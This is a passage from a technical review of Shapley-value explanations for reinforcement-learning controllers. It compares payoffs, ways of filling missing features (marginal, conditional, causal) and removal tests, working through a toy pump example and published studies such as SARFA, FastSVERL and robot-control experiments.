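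Their 2023 claim that explanations of a value function have no relation to behaviour or performance is therefore too strong. But the match in the dice game depends on its rules. The dice are the features and the actions replace them, so the controller should replace a die that lowers the predicted return. A pump controller can't replace a high power price with a low one, and a negative contribution from the price doesn't show whether to run or stop the pump.

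### Explaining one action against another

Most requests for an explanation imply a comparison, such as why the controller ran the pump instead of stopping it. Explanations that answer such questions are called contrastive. In *CrystalBox*, Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024) show how ordinary attributions can fail to provide one. Their example is a video-streaming controller that picks the quality of each few-second chunk. In one state it chose medium quality, so they used LIME to find the main features behind the medium-quality and high-quality actions. Both lists contained recent chunk sizes, recent transmission times and the amount of video in the buffer, so a network operator could not tell from them why the controller chose medium.

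Patel and colleagues suspect that other feature-based methods would also fail, because they use only the features of the current state. The pump example suggests a simpler cause. The tank level ranks first for both of the pump's actions, so comparing the two lists of top features would be just as uninformative. But subtracting one action's contributions from the other's gives 0 and 2. Lists of top features can therefore hide a difference between actions that is present in the attributions.

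An engineer can therefore fix much of this problem with existing methods. If a study reports exact SHAP values for every action, as the traffic-light study set out to do, a reader can subtract one action's values from another's, provided both sets were computed with the same background data. With sampled estimates, the errors in the two sets may not cancel, so it is safer to add the difference between the two Q-values to the network as an extra output and explain that output directly. Deep SHAP can also handle this output, because it is a weighted sum of two existing outputs.

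With more than two actions, the engineer has to choose which alternatives to compare the chosen action with. Suppose a drone's Q-values for stations A, B and C are 20, 19 and 5. A sensor reading that lowers only C's Q-value contributes to A's lead over C but not to its lead over B. An operator who asks why the drone chose A probably wants to know why it chose A over B, and an average over all the alternatives would mix the reasons for that choice with the reasons A beat C.

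A feature can also contribute to the difference between two Q-values without changing the action. If braking leads coasting by $10 + 3x$, where $x$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the feature contributes 3 to the lead when $x = 1$, but the controller brakes in either case. The attribution is misleading in another way at the first road junction. Both turns have a Q-value of 8 there, while at the second junction turning right is worth 10 less than turning left. The average difference is −5, so direction and distance each contribute 2.5 to raising it to 0 at the first junction, even though neither affects the return from there.

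Patel and colleagues propose a different kind of contrastive explanation, which splits the return instead of the state. The streaming controller's reward combines picture quality, changes in quality and stalling, so its Q-value is a sum of three parts:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Comparing the parts showed that medium quality was better because it led to less stalling. In a similar state where the controller chose high quality, no stalling penalty was predicted, so the better picture made high quality the better choice. An operator can use this explanation, but it doesn't show which sensor readings led the controller to predict stalling. The method also needs recorded data to replay in a simulator and a reward with meaningful parts. It trains a separate predictor on the results, so its explanation describes the estimated consequences of an action and may differ from the Q-values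 that the controller compared.

### Explaining the choice itself

The behaviour game attributes the choice of action itself to the features. For a DQN, ignoring exploration, the payoff is 1 in states where the action is greedy and 0 elsewhere. These contributions can't be derived from the existing SHAP values by linearity, because the greedy rule is not a weighted sum of the Q-values. The engineer has to recalculate the coalition values with this payoff as the output.

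The output that SHAP explains should not be the number of the chosen action. Beechey and colleagues criticise earlier studies that did this for discrete actions, because averaging over unknown features can produce a number that corresponds to no action. Even a whole-number average can be misleading. If a drone picks station 1 half the time and station 3 the other half, the average is 2, so the drone would appear to favour station 2.

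Contributions to the probability of an action leave out how much the action matters. The action with the highest Q-value gets probability 1 whether it leads by 0.001 or by 100. At the first road junction, the sign has a clear effect on the turn but none on the return. This difference can change how features rank. In one square of another small grid in Beechey and colleagues' 2023 paper, the horizontal coordinate contributes more than the vertical one to the probability of the best move, north. But the two contribute equally to the return, because knowing only the horizontal coordinate also makes the worst move, east, more likely.

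### Saliency for a particular action

Researchers who explain game-playing programs ran into the same problem with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image or board that matter most. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) gives an example from the chess program Stockfish. White's bishop move traps two black pieces. The white queen has no part in this tactic, but removing it lowers the expected return of every move. An earlier method scores a piece by how far the chosen move's Q-value drops when that piece is removed, so it marks the queen as important.

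Their own method, SARFA, first converts the Q-values into relative scores with the softmax function. For the chosen action $\hat{a}$, the score is

$$P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}.$$

SARFA then changes one feature and records how far this score drops, which is $\Delta p$. A change that shifts all Q-values equally leaves the score as it was, so the queen's saliency is low. The method also measures how much the change rearranges the scores of the other actions among themselves, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, $D_{KL}$. The saliency combines the two:

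$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}.$$

For the pump at (1, 1), switching the tank level to low reduces Q(run) by 16, and switching the power price to expensive reduces it by 6, so the earlier method would rank the tank level first. Under SARFA, the tank level has a saliency of 0, because Q(run) exceeds Q(stop) by 2 whether the tank is comfortable or low. The power price has a saliency of about 0.86. SARFA gives the same result for the shaped pump, because the softmax removes any term that all actions share.

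Puri and colleagues showed fifteen chess puzzles to forty players of intermediate to strong club level. The players solved 72% with SARFA's maps and 57% without a map. The comparison with the earlier Q-value method is less clear, because the paper's table gives it 25%, far below the result without a map, while the text describes its maps as slightly better than none. In a separate test on 100 puzzles, SARFA's maps agreed better than the earlier methods' with the pieces that three expert players had marked as important. Both tests measure whether the maps point to what matters in the position, but a program could find the right move in some other way and still get a map that experts approve of.

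SARFA has weaknesses that Shapley values avoid. It changes one feature at a time, so if two sensors carry the same information and the controller can act on either, changing only one may have no effect, and both may score zero. Its scores also depend on the scale of the reward. Dividing all the pump's Q-values by 10 changes none of its actions but reduces the power price's saliency from 0.86 to 0.18.

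The penalty for changing the other actions' relative values is questionable too. Puri and colleagues introduced it to remove features such as a black pawn whose absence would improve an alternative move without affecting the chosen one. But a greedy controller picks the action with the highest Q-value, so a feature that keeps an alternative's Q-value below that can be the reason for the choice. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 10, 5 and 9, and changing a feature raises the second to 12, so the controller switches from the first action to the second. The penalty lowers that feature's saliency from 0.76 to 0.32.

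### Explaining the return achieved

The outcome game covers the stakes that the other repairs omit, but an engineer can't compute it from the network alone. The engineer has to estimate the return the controller would get if it acted on partial information, usually by running it many times in a simulator for each coalition. For the pump, the Q-values could replace these runs only because the calculation assumed that the Q-values were accurate.

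The results also need careful interpretation, because even a method's designers can find a plausible explanation for a ranking that is the wrong way round. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues reported that, for a simulated taxi, the vertical coordinate contributed more to the return than the horizontal one. They reasoned that knowing the vertical coordinate stops the taxi from trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the two contributions. They still consider the earlier explanation partly right, but it covered only some of the coalitions.

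Behaviour and outcome contributions both depend on what the controller would do without some of its readings. At the first junction, direction and distance each contribute 0.25 if the vehicle can recognise the junction from either reading alone. A vehicle that follows the arrow when it can see it, and otherwise turns at random, takes the same turn when it has both readings. But for that vehicle, direction contributes 0.5 to turning right and distance contributes nothing.

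## Which states should stand in for missing features?

Dividing a Q-value among the features also requires an assumption about missing readings, because a DQN has no output for a partly known state. If the tank level were left blank, the network would probably receive a zero, a value halfway between low and comfortable that the pump never receives as a reading.

Beechey and colleagues consider two ways to get the controller's own output when features are missing. One is to reserve a special input value that means "unknown", but a controller trained without this value has not learned to treat it as a missing reading. The other is to train a new controller for each subset of features. Each new controller solves a different problem from the original, so its choices may reveal little about the original, and training may not converge when important features are hidden. Beechey and colleagues also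 describe work by Wäldchen and colleagues (2022), who masked features during training but limited how many they masked at once to keep training stable. This approach misses any feature that matters only when many others are missing.

Most engineers therefore leave the trained network alone and fill the gaps with values from other states.

### Three ways to fill the gaps

The simplest method copies the unknown features from a single reference state $r$:

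$$v_{\text{ref}}(K) = Q(s_K, r_{\bar{K}}; a).$$

Marginal filling is the averaging rule used for the pump so far. It takes the unknown features from many background states, whether or not they fit the known ones:

$$v_{\text{mar}}(K) = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_K, X_{\bar{K}}; a)\right].$$

Conditional filling, the rule in the prediction game, averages only over states that match the known features:

$$v_{\text{con}}(K) = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(X; a) \mid X_K = s_K\right].$$

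Suppose an engineer explains Q(run) at (1, 1) using the reference state (1, −1), in which the tank level is comfortable and power is expensive. The base value is then 13. The tank level contributes 0 because it is the same in both states, and the power price contributes 6. Marginal and conditional filling instead give the base value of 10 worked out earlier, with contributions of 7 from the tank level and 2 from the power price. The two methods agree here because all four states are equally likely, which makes the features independent.

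Now suppose that the two features always agree, so the pump spends half its time in (1, 1) and half in (−1, −1). The base value is (19 + 5)/2 = 12 under both averaging rules, but the rules differ when one feature is known:

| Known features | Marginal filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| Tank level only | (19 + 13)/2 = 16 | 19 |
| Power price only | (19 + 3)/2 = 11 | 19 |
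| Both | 19 | 19 |

Under marginal filling, the tank level adds 4 or 8, depending on the order, and the power price adds −1 or 3, so their average contributions are 6 and 1. Under conditional filling, either reading determines the whole state, so whichever comes first adds 7 and the other adds nothing, and each feature contributes 3.5 on average.

| How the gaps are filled | Base value | Tank level | Power price |
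|---|---|---|---|
| Reference state (1, −1) | 13 | 0 | 6 |
| Independent features, marginal or conditional | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Features that always agree, marginal | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Features that always agree, conditional | 12 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Every row adds up to 19, so local accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. The uniqueness theorem doesn't give one either, because it assumes the characteristic function has already been chosen. Although the network, state and action are the same in every row, the tank level ranks last, first or equal with the power price, depending on the row.

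The rows also differ in which states they use. When the features always agree, the pump never enters (1, −1) or (−1, 1), but marginal filling still uses the values of Q(run) at those states, 13 and 3. The reference state (1, −1) would never occur either. Conditional filling uses only the two states that do occur. If 20 features all rose and fell together, marginal filling would use an impossible state for every coalition except the empty and full ones.

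### The case for setting inputs freely

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend marginal filling even when features are correlated. They see attribution as a causal question about how the network's output changes if we set some of its inputs.

Setting a value is different from observing it. Anyone who sees that the tank is comfortable can infer that power is cheap, if the two always agree. But typing "comfortable" into the network's first input does nothing to the second. Causal theory marks the difference with the operator "do", which stands for setting a variable from outside. If $Y$ is the network's output, then

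$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid do(X_K = s_K)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_K, X_{\bar{K}}; a)\right],$$

which is marginal filling. The unknown features keep their usual relations to one another, and only their link to the known ones is cut. Janzing and colleagues separate the features of the real object from the numbers that a program receives. Only the numbers cause the output, so an engineer can use the formula without knowing how tank levels and power prices affect each other in the world.

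Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average, which Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation of the conditional average, was the right quantity to compute, and that later attempts to estimate the conditional average more accurately made SHAP worse.

Janzing and colleagues' main example is the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where both features are 0 or 1 and always equal. Conditional filling gives the second feature a contribution of 0.25 when it is 1 and −0.25 when it is 0, although the function never uses it. Marginal filling gives it 0. They credit Sundararajan and Najmi with pointing out this problem earlier, in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019). The nonzero contribution doesn't contradict the nullity axiom, which applies to players in the game, not inputs to the function. Under conditional filling, adding $x_2$ to the empty coalition changes the value, so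 $x_2$ is not a null player even though the function doesn't use it.

The pump has a similar case. Imagine a second network with

$$\tilde{Q}(\text{run}) = 12 + 7x_2,$$

which ignores the tank level. It outputs 19 at (1, 1) and 5 at (−1, −1), exactly as the original does. If the features always agree, conditional filling gives 3.5 and 3.5 for both networks. Marginal filling gives 6 and 1 for the original, and 0 and 7 for the new one. The difference would matter if the tank sensor stuck at "low" while the true state was (1, 1). The original network's Q(run) would fall from 19 to 3, while the other's would stay at 19. Conditional attributions can't warn the engineer about this.

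The problem remains with a better payoff, the difference Q(run) − Q(stop) = $2x_2$, which determines the pump's action. Marginal filling correctly assigns the whole difference of 2 to the power price. When the two features always agree, conditional filling assigns 1 to each, so half the credit for the choice goes to a reading that never affects it.

Janzing and colleagues also tested both kinds of Shapley value on linear functions, for which they took the correct attribution to be each feature's weight times its distance from its mean. They used simulated data with 3 and 10 correlated features, and linear models fitted to smartphone motion data, with 1,000 runs of each experiment. Marginal filling came closer to this standard because, for a linear function, the marginal Shapley value equals the weight times the distance from the mean, however correlated the features are. The experiments therefore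 show how far conditional values depart from marginal ones, and someone who prefers conditional filling would not accept the standard.

### The case for staying with real states

Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional filling. They cite Frye and colleagues for the point that marginal filling creates impossible combinations of feature values when features depend on one another. Beechey and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a change in the network's output if the network is responding to a state that cannot exist.

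This objection is serious for a DQN, because training corrects the Q-values only in states that the controller has visited. If the pump never enters (1, −1) or (−1, 1), the network's outputs there are by-products of its initial weights and structure. Two training runs could produce the two networks above, which agree in every state the pump enters, and marginal filling would rank their features in opposite orders. The networks do differ, as Janzing and colleagues would insist, but while the sensors work, the difference doesn't affect any Q-value the controller uses.

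Beechey and colleagues also reply to the example of the unused feature that neural networks tend to use all their inputs to some degree, so true irrelevance is rare outside contrived cases. That is probably right, but the same problem arises when a network barely uses a feature, and tiny weights are common enough in trained networks. If the second network were $12 + 7x_2 + 0.01x_1$, it would technically use the tank level, and conditional filling would still give the tank level half the credit.

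Conditional values measure how much information each feature gives about the network's output. If the tank level and the power price always agree, a person who sees only one of them can predict Q(run) equally well from either. Equal shares are therefore correct as a measure of information, whichever of the two readings the network uses.

Another example from Sundararajan and Najmi, also discussed by Janzing and colleagues, poses a problem for both marginal and conditional filling. Suppose a network adds the lengths of two independent queues, each of length 1 or 2. The first queue has length 2 in 90% of states and the second in 50%. When both are 2, the output is 4 and the base value is 1.9 + 1.5 = 3.4. The first queue contributes 0.1 and the second 0.5, although the network treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry. A single reference state with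 both queues at 1 would give each a contribution of 1.

Janzing and colleagues find the unequal shares reasonable because the attribution explains why the output differs from its average, and a value further from its own average accounts for more of that difference. This is a good defence of the numbers, but it limits what an engineer can learn from them about the network. The first queue's contribution is small because its length is close to average, even though changing either queue by 1 would change the output by the same amount.

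### Choosing by the question

The two sides may be answering different questions. Beechey and colleagues accept that the choice of how to fill in missing features "may ultimately depend on the user", provided the user understands the assumptions behind it.

For the pump, an engineer who wants to know how the network would respond to a broken tank sensor should use marginal filling. A faulty sensor produces combinations of readings, such as (−1, 1), that are impossible when the sensor works, and the engineer needs to see how the network behaves there. If the sensor is known to fail by reading "low", a reference state with that reading is better still. An operator who asks why the predicted return is lower than an hour ago should use the state from an hour ago as the reference. Conditional filling suits someone who wants to know what each reading reveals about the predicted return, for instance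 to decide which one to show on a small display.

This reply resolves the dispute only when people say which question they are asking. The label "feature importance" leaves the question unspecified, and readers will usually take a chart with that label to show what the controller relies on. For that reading, the case for marginal filling is stronger, because only marginal filling distinguishes a network that uses the tank level from one that ignores it. But the engineer should check how many of the filled-in states could occur, because a ranking computed mostly from impossible states may change the next time the network is trained.

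### The controller makes its own background data

A controller affects which states it will see, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the data exist before the model does. Beechey and colleagues therefore average over the steady-state distribution $p^{\pi}(s)$, the probability that a controller following policy $\pi$ is in state $s$. For example, each of the two road junctions has a steady-state probability of 0.5. The base value is the average Q-value under this distribution, so changing the policy can change the base value even if every Q-value stays the same.

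The policy can also create correlations. The pump runs when power is cheap and stops when it is expensive. If prices stay the same for long enough, the tank will be comfortable during cheap periods and low during expensive ones, so the two features will agree almost all the time. A pump that ran at random while exploring would produce no such link. The same trained network could then have three different sets of background data:

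| Background data | Base value | Marginal contributions | Conditional contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration: features independent | 10 | 7 and 2 | 7 and 2 |
| Replay memory: half exploration, half deployment | 11 | 6.5 and 1.5 | 5.25 and 2.75 |
| Deployment: features always agree | 12 | 6 and 1 | 3.5 and 3.5 |

Each pair gives the contributions of tank level and power price, in that order, to Q(run) at (1, 1). Marginal filling is less sensitive here because each feature is still +1 half the time in all three samples. Its attributions would change more if deployment also made one value more common, for example by keeping the tank comfortable 90% of the time.

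A DQN already stores a replay memory for training, so the memory is a convenient source of background states. But it holds states from earlier policies and from random actions, so its average reflects a mixture of controllers rather than the one deployed. States recorded during deployment match the controller in use, but they include few of the rare states in which an explanation may be needed most.

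Studies don't always report which distribution they draw the background states from. Beechey and colleagues criticise Rizzo and colleagues (2019), who applied SHAP to a policy's action probabilities, for not specifying this distribution. Without it, readers can't tell which states the "average" prediction is averaged over.

### Adding knowledge of causes

Janzing and colleagues apply the "do" operator to the numbers that enter the network, while Heskes and colleagues, in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), apply it to the things in the world that those numbers describe. Heskes and colleagues object that other methods leave out how a change in one feature may change another. Their values measure a feature's total effect on the prediction and can separate it into a direct effect and an indirect effect through other features.

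For the deployed pump, cheap power leads to a comfortable tank, but filling the tank by hand doesn't make power cheap. Setting the price to "cheap" therefore determines both features and gives a value of 19. Setting the tank level to "comfortable" leaves the price as likely to be high as low, which gives 16. With a base value of 12, the tank level contributes (4 + 0)/2 = 2 and the power price (7 + 3)/2 = 5. Only 1 of the price's 5 is direct, and the other 4 come through the tank level. The power price ranks first, although marginal filling on the same data ranked it far behind.

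*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation Controlled using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares causal and marginal Shapley values on a real robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. The controller, trained with DDPG, outputs actions directly, so the Shapley values explain actions rather than Q-values. Its eight input features are three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its four outputs move the three joints and open or close the gripper.

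They recorded 15 test episodes and chose three moments to explain, one each of the arm pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. The episodes without these moments supplied the background data. For the causal values, they also had to specify which features affect which. They put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and last the lever's current angle.

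Causal values generally gave more weight to the joint angles, and marginal values to the two distances. In the pulling event, the distances made up over half of the total size of the marginal contributions for three of the four actions. The two groups of features carry much of the same information because the joint angles determine the gripper's position. Remman and colleagues think the joint angles deserve the higher rank because the actions control them, and conclude that causal knowledge can produce explanations closer to human intuition.

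Results from the grasping event suggest the opposite. Marginal filling ranked the lever's current angle highest, while the causal method ranked it lowest overall. Remman and colleagues call this curious, since the arm needs the lever's position to grasp it. They suspect that the causal method gave some of the lever's credit to features earlier in the ordering. The ordering may be wrong for that moment, because the arm can move the lever only while touching it and had only just made contact. Causes in a control loop also run both ways over time, since the lever's angle affects where the controller moves the joints next.

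The software forced further compromises. The target angle had to have a place in the ordering, although it affects none of the other features, and the joint angles had to be treated as affecting the gripper opening. The target angle got about the same contribution under both methods, so its place in the ordering seems to have done no harm. The study shows that how missing features are filled in changes the explanation of a real controller. Which explanation is correct remains open, because the study used only three hand-picked moments and had no standard but intuition.

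### Learning the conditional averages

Conditional filling is also difficult in practice because the engineer needs an average over matching states for every coalition, weighted by how often the controller visits each state. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) introduce FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate these averages and the resulting contributions. They tested it on DQN controllers.

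The first network learns the characteristic function. Its inputs are states in which a value outside the normal range replaces some of the features, and it learns to predict the controller's output for the full state, such as the probability of an action. Unlike the original controller, this network is trained on masked states throughout. States that share the same known features become the same input once masked, so the network's squared error is smallest when it predicts the average of the controller's outputs for those states, which is the conditional value. If the pump's features are independent and the only known feature is that the tank is comfortable, the controller's output is 19 half the time and 13 the other half. The network's best prediction is then 16, and its average squared error for that input can't fall below 9.

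A second network, trained with the same weighted regression as Kernel SHAP, then takes a state and outputs the contributions of all features at once. If the contributions don't add up to the correct total, the method divides the difference equally among the features. As with Kernel SHAP, a correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual contributions are right.

To explain the return achieved, Beechey and Şimşek also train a value network that takes the state to be explained and the known features as extra inputs, so they don't need a separate set of simulations for every state and coalition. The network can learn from newly collected data or from the controller's stored experience. It learned faster from stored experience in their test, but this works only if the stored experience covers the states that a partly informed controller would reach.

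Accuracy was measured on a Mastermind game with two-letter codes and two guesses, which has 8 features and 53 states, few enough to calculate exact values. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour values, the outcome values and the outcome contributions. That is small but not negligible. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which could easily reverse the order of two features that contribute 0.25 and 0.15. A contribution network trained on estimated coalition values was also less accurate than one trained on exact values, so errors accumulated.

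The largest game for which Beechey and Şimşek could check behaviour and prediction contributions has 15 features and over 100,000 states. They also trained the networks on games with 24 to 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. Training on these games settled reliably, after roughly a million updates for the behaviour values. They stress that stable training does not measure accuracy, since the second network may have learned to explain the first network's mistakes.

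The source of the background data also affected accuracy in their experiments on the small Mastermind game. Estimates of the behaviour values had the lowest error when they used states visited by the final policy, and the highest when they used the unweighted replay memory. Using the replay memory with weights meant to correct for the older policies gave an error in between.

The weight for a stored step is the probability that the current policy $\pi$ would take the recorded action, divided by the probability under the policy $\pi_t$ that took it:

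$$w_t = \frac{\pi(s_t, a_t)}{\pi_t(s_t, a_t)}.$$

Beechey and Şimşek use this ratio in place of the exact correction, which would compare how often the two policies visit the state. The ratio can be a poor substitute, as it is for the pump. When exploring at random, the pump takes each action with probability 0.5, so a stored step has a weight of 2 if the action matches the current policy and 0 if it doesn't. The average weight is 1 in every state, so the states (1, −1) and (−1, 1) keep half of the total weight, although the deployed pump never enters them.

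The same is true of any controller, given enough data, as long as the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one would take. The improvement in Mastermind may have come from the replay memory's limited size, which keeps the weights from averaging out exactly. In a small grid world, the raw weights increased the error compared with using no weights, and rescaling them within each training batch reduced it.

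Explanations can also go out of date as a controller learns. In another Mastermind experiment, Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside the controller and tracked the error in the contributions to predicted return. The error rose sharply when the policy improved quickly if they made only one or two explanation updates for each policy update, but it stayed relatively low with 10 or 50.

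They also tested a faster method that drops the first network. For each coalition value in the regression, this method picks one stored state that matches the known features and uses the controller's output for that state. A single state gives a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out over training. In the small Mastermind game, this method halved the total training time and was as accurate as using exact coalition values.

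Finding a matching state is easy in Mastermind, where each feature has only a few possible values. But a compressor's pressure sensor might read 7.934 bar, and the replay memory may contain no other state with that reading. Beechey and Şimşek identify continuous states as a key challenge and suggest training another model to represent the steady-state distribution between the stored examples. An engineer would have to validate that model too, since it would determine which states count as realistic.

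## Do the top-ranked features matter most?

A set of SHAP values describes only one state, however well an engineer chooses the payoff and the background data. To rank features for the whole controller, the engineer has to combine the values from many states into one number per feature. Simply averaging them does not work, because the average is zero.

### Why signed contributions cancel

In their 2025 framework, Beechey and colleagues average each feature's contributions over the steady-state distribution, which weights each state by how often the controller visits it. They prove that the average contribution to behaviour is zero for every policy, action and feature:

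$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^{\pi}}\left[\phi_i(v_{\text{beh}})\right] = 0.$$

An average SHAP value of zero doesn't show whether a feature is important, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. The power price determines every action of the pump, but it contributes 0.5 to the probability of running when power is cheap and −0.5 when power is expensive, so its average contribution is 0. Contributions to predicted return can cancel in the same way.

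Beechey and colleagues attribute the result to efficiency, because Shapley values divide up the output's departure from its average, and these departures average zero over all states. But efficiency only constrains the total, so one feature could still average 1 and another −1. Their proof rules this out by considering one coalition at a time. Under conditional filling, a coalition's value in a given state is the average output over all states that have the same values for the coalition's features. Averaging that value over every state gives the overall average output, whichever features the coalition contains. Adding a feature therefore leaves the coalition's average value unchanged, so the feature's Shapley value also averages zero.

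One of their examples, Gridworld-B, shows the cancellation. The controller starts in square 1 or square 2 with equal probability, loses 1 point per move and gains 10 on reaching the goal. It moves east from square 1 to square 2, then north through squares 3 and 4 to the goal. Its features are the horizontal coordinate $x$ and the vertical coordinate $y$. From the returns and the visit frequencies, we can calculate what each coordinate contributes to the predicted return:

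| Square | Share of decisions | Return | Contribution of $x$ | Contribution of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 6 | −1.19 | −0.52 |
| 2 | 2/7 | 7 | 0.31 | −1.02 |
| 3 | 2/7 | 8 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 2/7 | 9 | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| Weighted average | | 7.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average size | | | 0.34 | 0.73 |

In square 1, for instance, knowing $x$ alone lowers the prediction from 7.71 to 6. Knowing $y$ alone lowers it to 6.67, the average over squares 1 and 2. The contribution of $x$ is the average of its effect when added first, −1.71, and its effect when added after $y$, −0.67.

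The proof assumes conditional filling, but the SHAP package normally uses marginal filling. The contributions also cancel with marginal filling if the background data have the same distribution as the states being explained. For example, explaining the pump's state (1, 1) against the background state (−1, 1) gives the tank level a contribution of 16, and swapping the two states gives −16. The same cancellation occurs for every pair of states, so the average over all pairs is zero.

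If the two distributions differ, the averages can be nonzero, but they then describe the difference between the samples. Suppose the engineer explains the deployed pump's two states, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), against background data from exploration, which cover all four states equally. The tank level contributes 7 and −5, and the power price contributes 2 and 0, so each averages 1. These averages add up to 2, the difference between the average Q(run) in deployment (12) and during exploration (10). Their equality does not mean that the controller relies equally on the two readings.

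### What absolute values restore and lose

Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the cancellation. It gives scores of 6 for the pump's tank level and 1 for the power price, and 0.34 and 0.73 for the grid coordinates. But these scores are no longer Shapley values and lose some of the properties that made SHAP attractive.

One of these is efficiency. The pump's two scores add up to 7, but Q(run) differs from its base value by only 6 on average, so the scores are not shares of that difference.

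Linearity also fails, which matters more for a controller that compares actions. The bar charts for running and stopping the pump both show 6 for the first feature and 1 for the second. Subtracting one chart from the other gives 0 for both features, but their mean absolute contributions to the difference between the two Q-values are 0 and 2. Comparing actions by subtraction therefore requires the signed values for each state.

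A different payoff can avoid the cancellation without absolute values. Beechey and colleagues describe a method by Covert, Lundberg and Lee in which a coalition's payoff depends on how accurately a model can predict from the known features. For the pump, we can measure accuracy by the mean squared error in predicting Q(run). The error is 41 if neither feature is known, 5 if only the tank level is known, 40 if only the power price is known, and 0 if both are known. The tank level reduces the error by 36 if it is added first and by 40 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 38. The power price's share is 3, and the two shares add up to 41.

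This score is a Shapley value for the whole set of states. It still ranks the tank level first because its payoff is based on the Q-value rather than the choice of action.

### Hiding one feature at a time

A more direct test of importance is to remove a feature and measure how much worse the controller performs. Engelhardt and colleagues did this for the agents from their background-sample experiment. One of the six tasks is to land a spacecraft, and the other five are to make a robot move forward quickly. They trained the agents with TD3 or TQC, algorithms for continuous actions, so the SHAP values explain engine thrusts and joint torques instead of Q-values.

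Each agent outputs between two and eight numbers at every step, so a feature has several mean absolute SHAP values. To combine them, Engelhardt and colleagues divide the value for each output $a_k$ by that output's standard deviation and average over all $A$ outputs:

$$I_i = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{k=1}^{A}\frac{I_i(a_k)}{\sigma(a_k)}.$$

Without the division, an output with a wide range would dominate the ranking.

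They computed the importance scores from 1,000 states, with 1,000 background states, so the mismatches they found are unlikely to come from too small a sample. They then ran each agent for 100 episodes per feature, with that feature fixed at its average value. If the scores reflect how much the agent's performance depends on each feature, fixing a high-scoring feature should lower the return more than fixing a low-scoring one, which would produce a negative correlation between score and return.

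| Task | Features | Return with all features | Correlation | Variation in return explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 353.5 | −0.909 | 83% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 278.5 | −0.829 | 69% |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,470 | −0.687 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | 5,967 | −0.557 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 12,098 | −0.530 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | 3,660 | −0.036 | 0.1% |

In five of the six tasks, the ranking gave useful information about which features the agent needed, but the order was far from reliable. In HalfCheetah, the scores explain little more than a quarter of the variation in return, and in the more complex tasks, hiding a lower-ranked feature often did more damage than hiding a higher-ranked one. The correlations come from one trained agent per task, so they do not show how much the result would vary between training runs.

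Errors at the bottom of the ranking could be dangerous. Engelhardt and colleagues watched episodes in which hiding a low-scoring feature ruined performance. In every case, either the robot fell over or the simulator stopped the episode because a reading left its permitted range. An engineer who used the ranking to choose which sensors to remove might remove one the robot needs to stay upright.

A likely reason is that mean absolute SHAP measures how much the action changes but not the effect of that change. A small error in torque may topple a one-legged robot such as Hopper but hardly slow a swimming one. Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that breakdowns are more likely in unstable tasks. They also suspect that SHAP handles interactions between features poorly, and leave both ideas to later work.

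A ranking based on Q-values can also put a feature first that has no effect on the action, a problem this study did not test for. Fixing the pump's top-ranked feature, the tank level, would change no action. Fixing the power price at its average of 0 would make the two Q-values equal in every state, so the controller could choose correctly only by luck. An engineer could test a DQN by fixing each reading in turn, counting how often the greedy action changes, and then measuring the return.

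### What a fixed reading can show

Fixing a feature at its average imitates a sensor stuck at that value well, but is less like a controller that can detect that the feature is missing. The average may also be a value that never occurs, so a fall in return may partly reflect the network's response to unfamiliar inputs.

In Hopper, hiding any one of the 11 features from a trained agent caused almost the same drastic drop in return, so the SHAP scores had almost no differences to predict. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore trained new agents, each with one feature set to zero throughout training and testing. Their returns were much higher than when a feature was hidden only after training. The agent with all its features had a return of 3,660, and the new agents reached at least about 3,000 except when the missing feature was the thigh angle, the torso angle or the angular velocity of the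 foot.

The original agent thus depended heavily on several readings that the task hardly required. SHAP values describe the original agent, so, as Engelhardt and colleagues point out, they should not be expected to predict the returns of agents trained without a feature. An engineer choosing sensors for a new robot would need to retrain the agent. To test what happens if a sensor fails on an existing robot, the engineer would instead hide its reading without retraining.

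Removal tests share SARFA's weakness with features that back each other up. Engelhardt and colleagues found that hiding several features together often destroyed performance even when hiding each one alone had little effect. Suppose the pump has two power-price sensors, $x_2$ and $x_3$, which always agree, and that

$$Q(\text{run}) - Q(\text{stop}) = x_2 + x_3.$$

Fixing either sensor at 0 halves the difference but never changes its sign, so the controller takes the same actions. Fixing both makes the difference zero everywhere. Testing one feature at a time would therefore make both sensors look unimportant. SHAP applied to this difference gives each sensor a mean absolute value of 1, which better describes how the network uses them. When a SHAP ranking and a removal test disagree, the removal test may be the one that is wrong.

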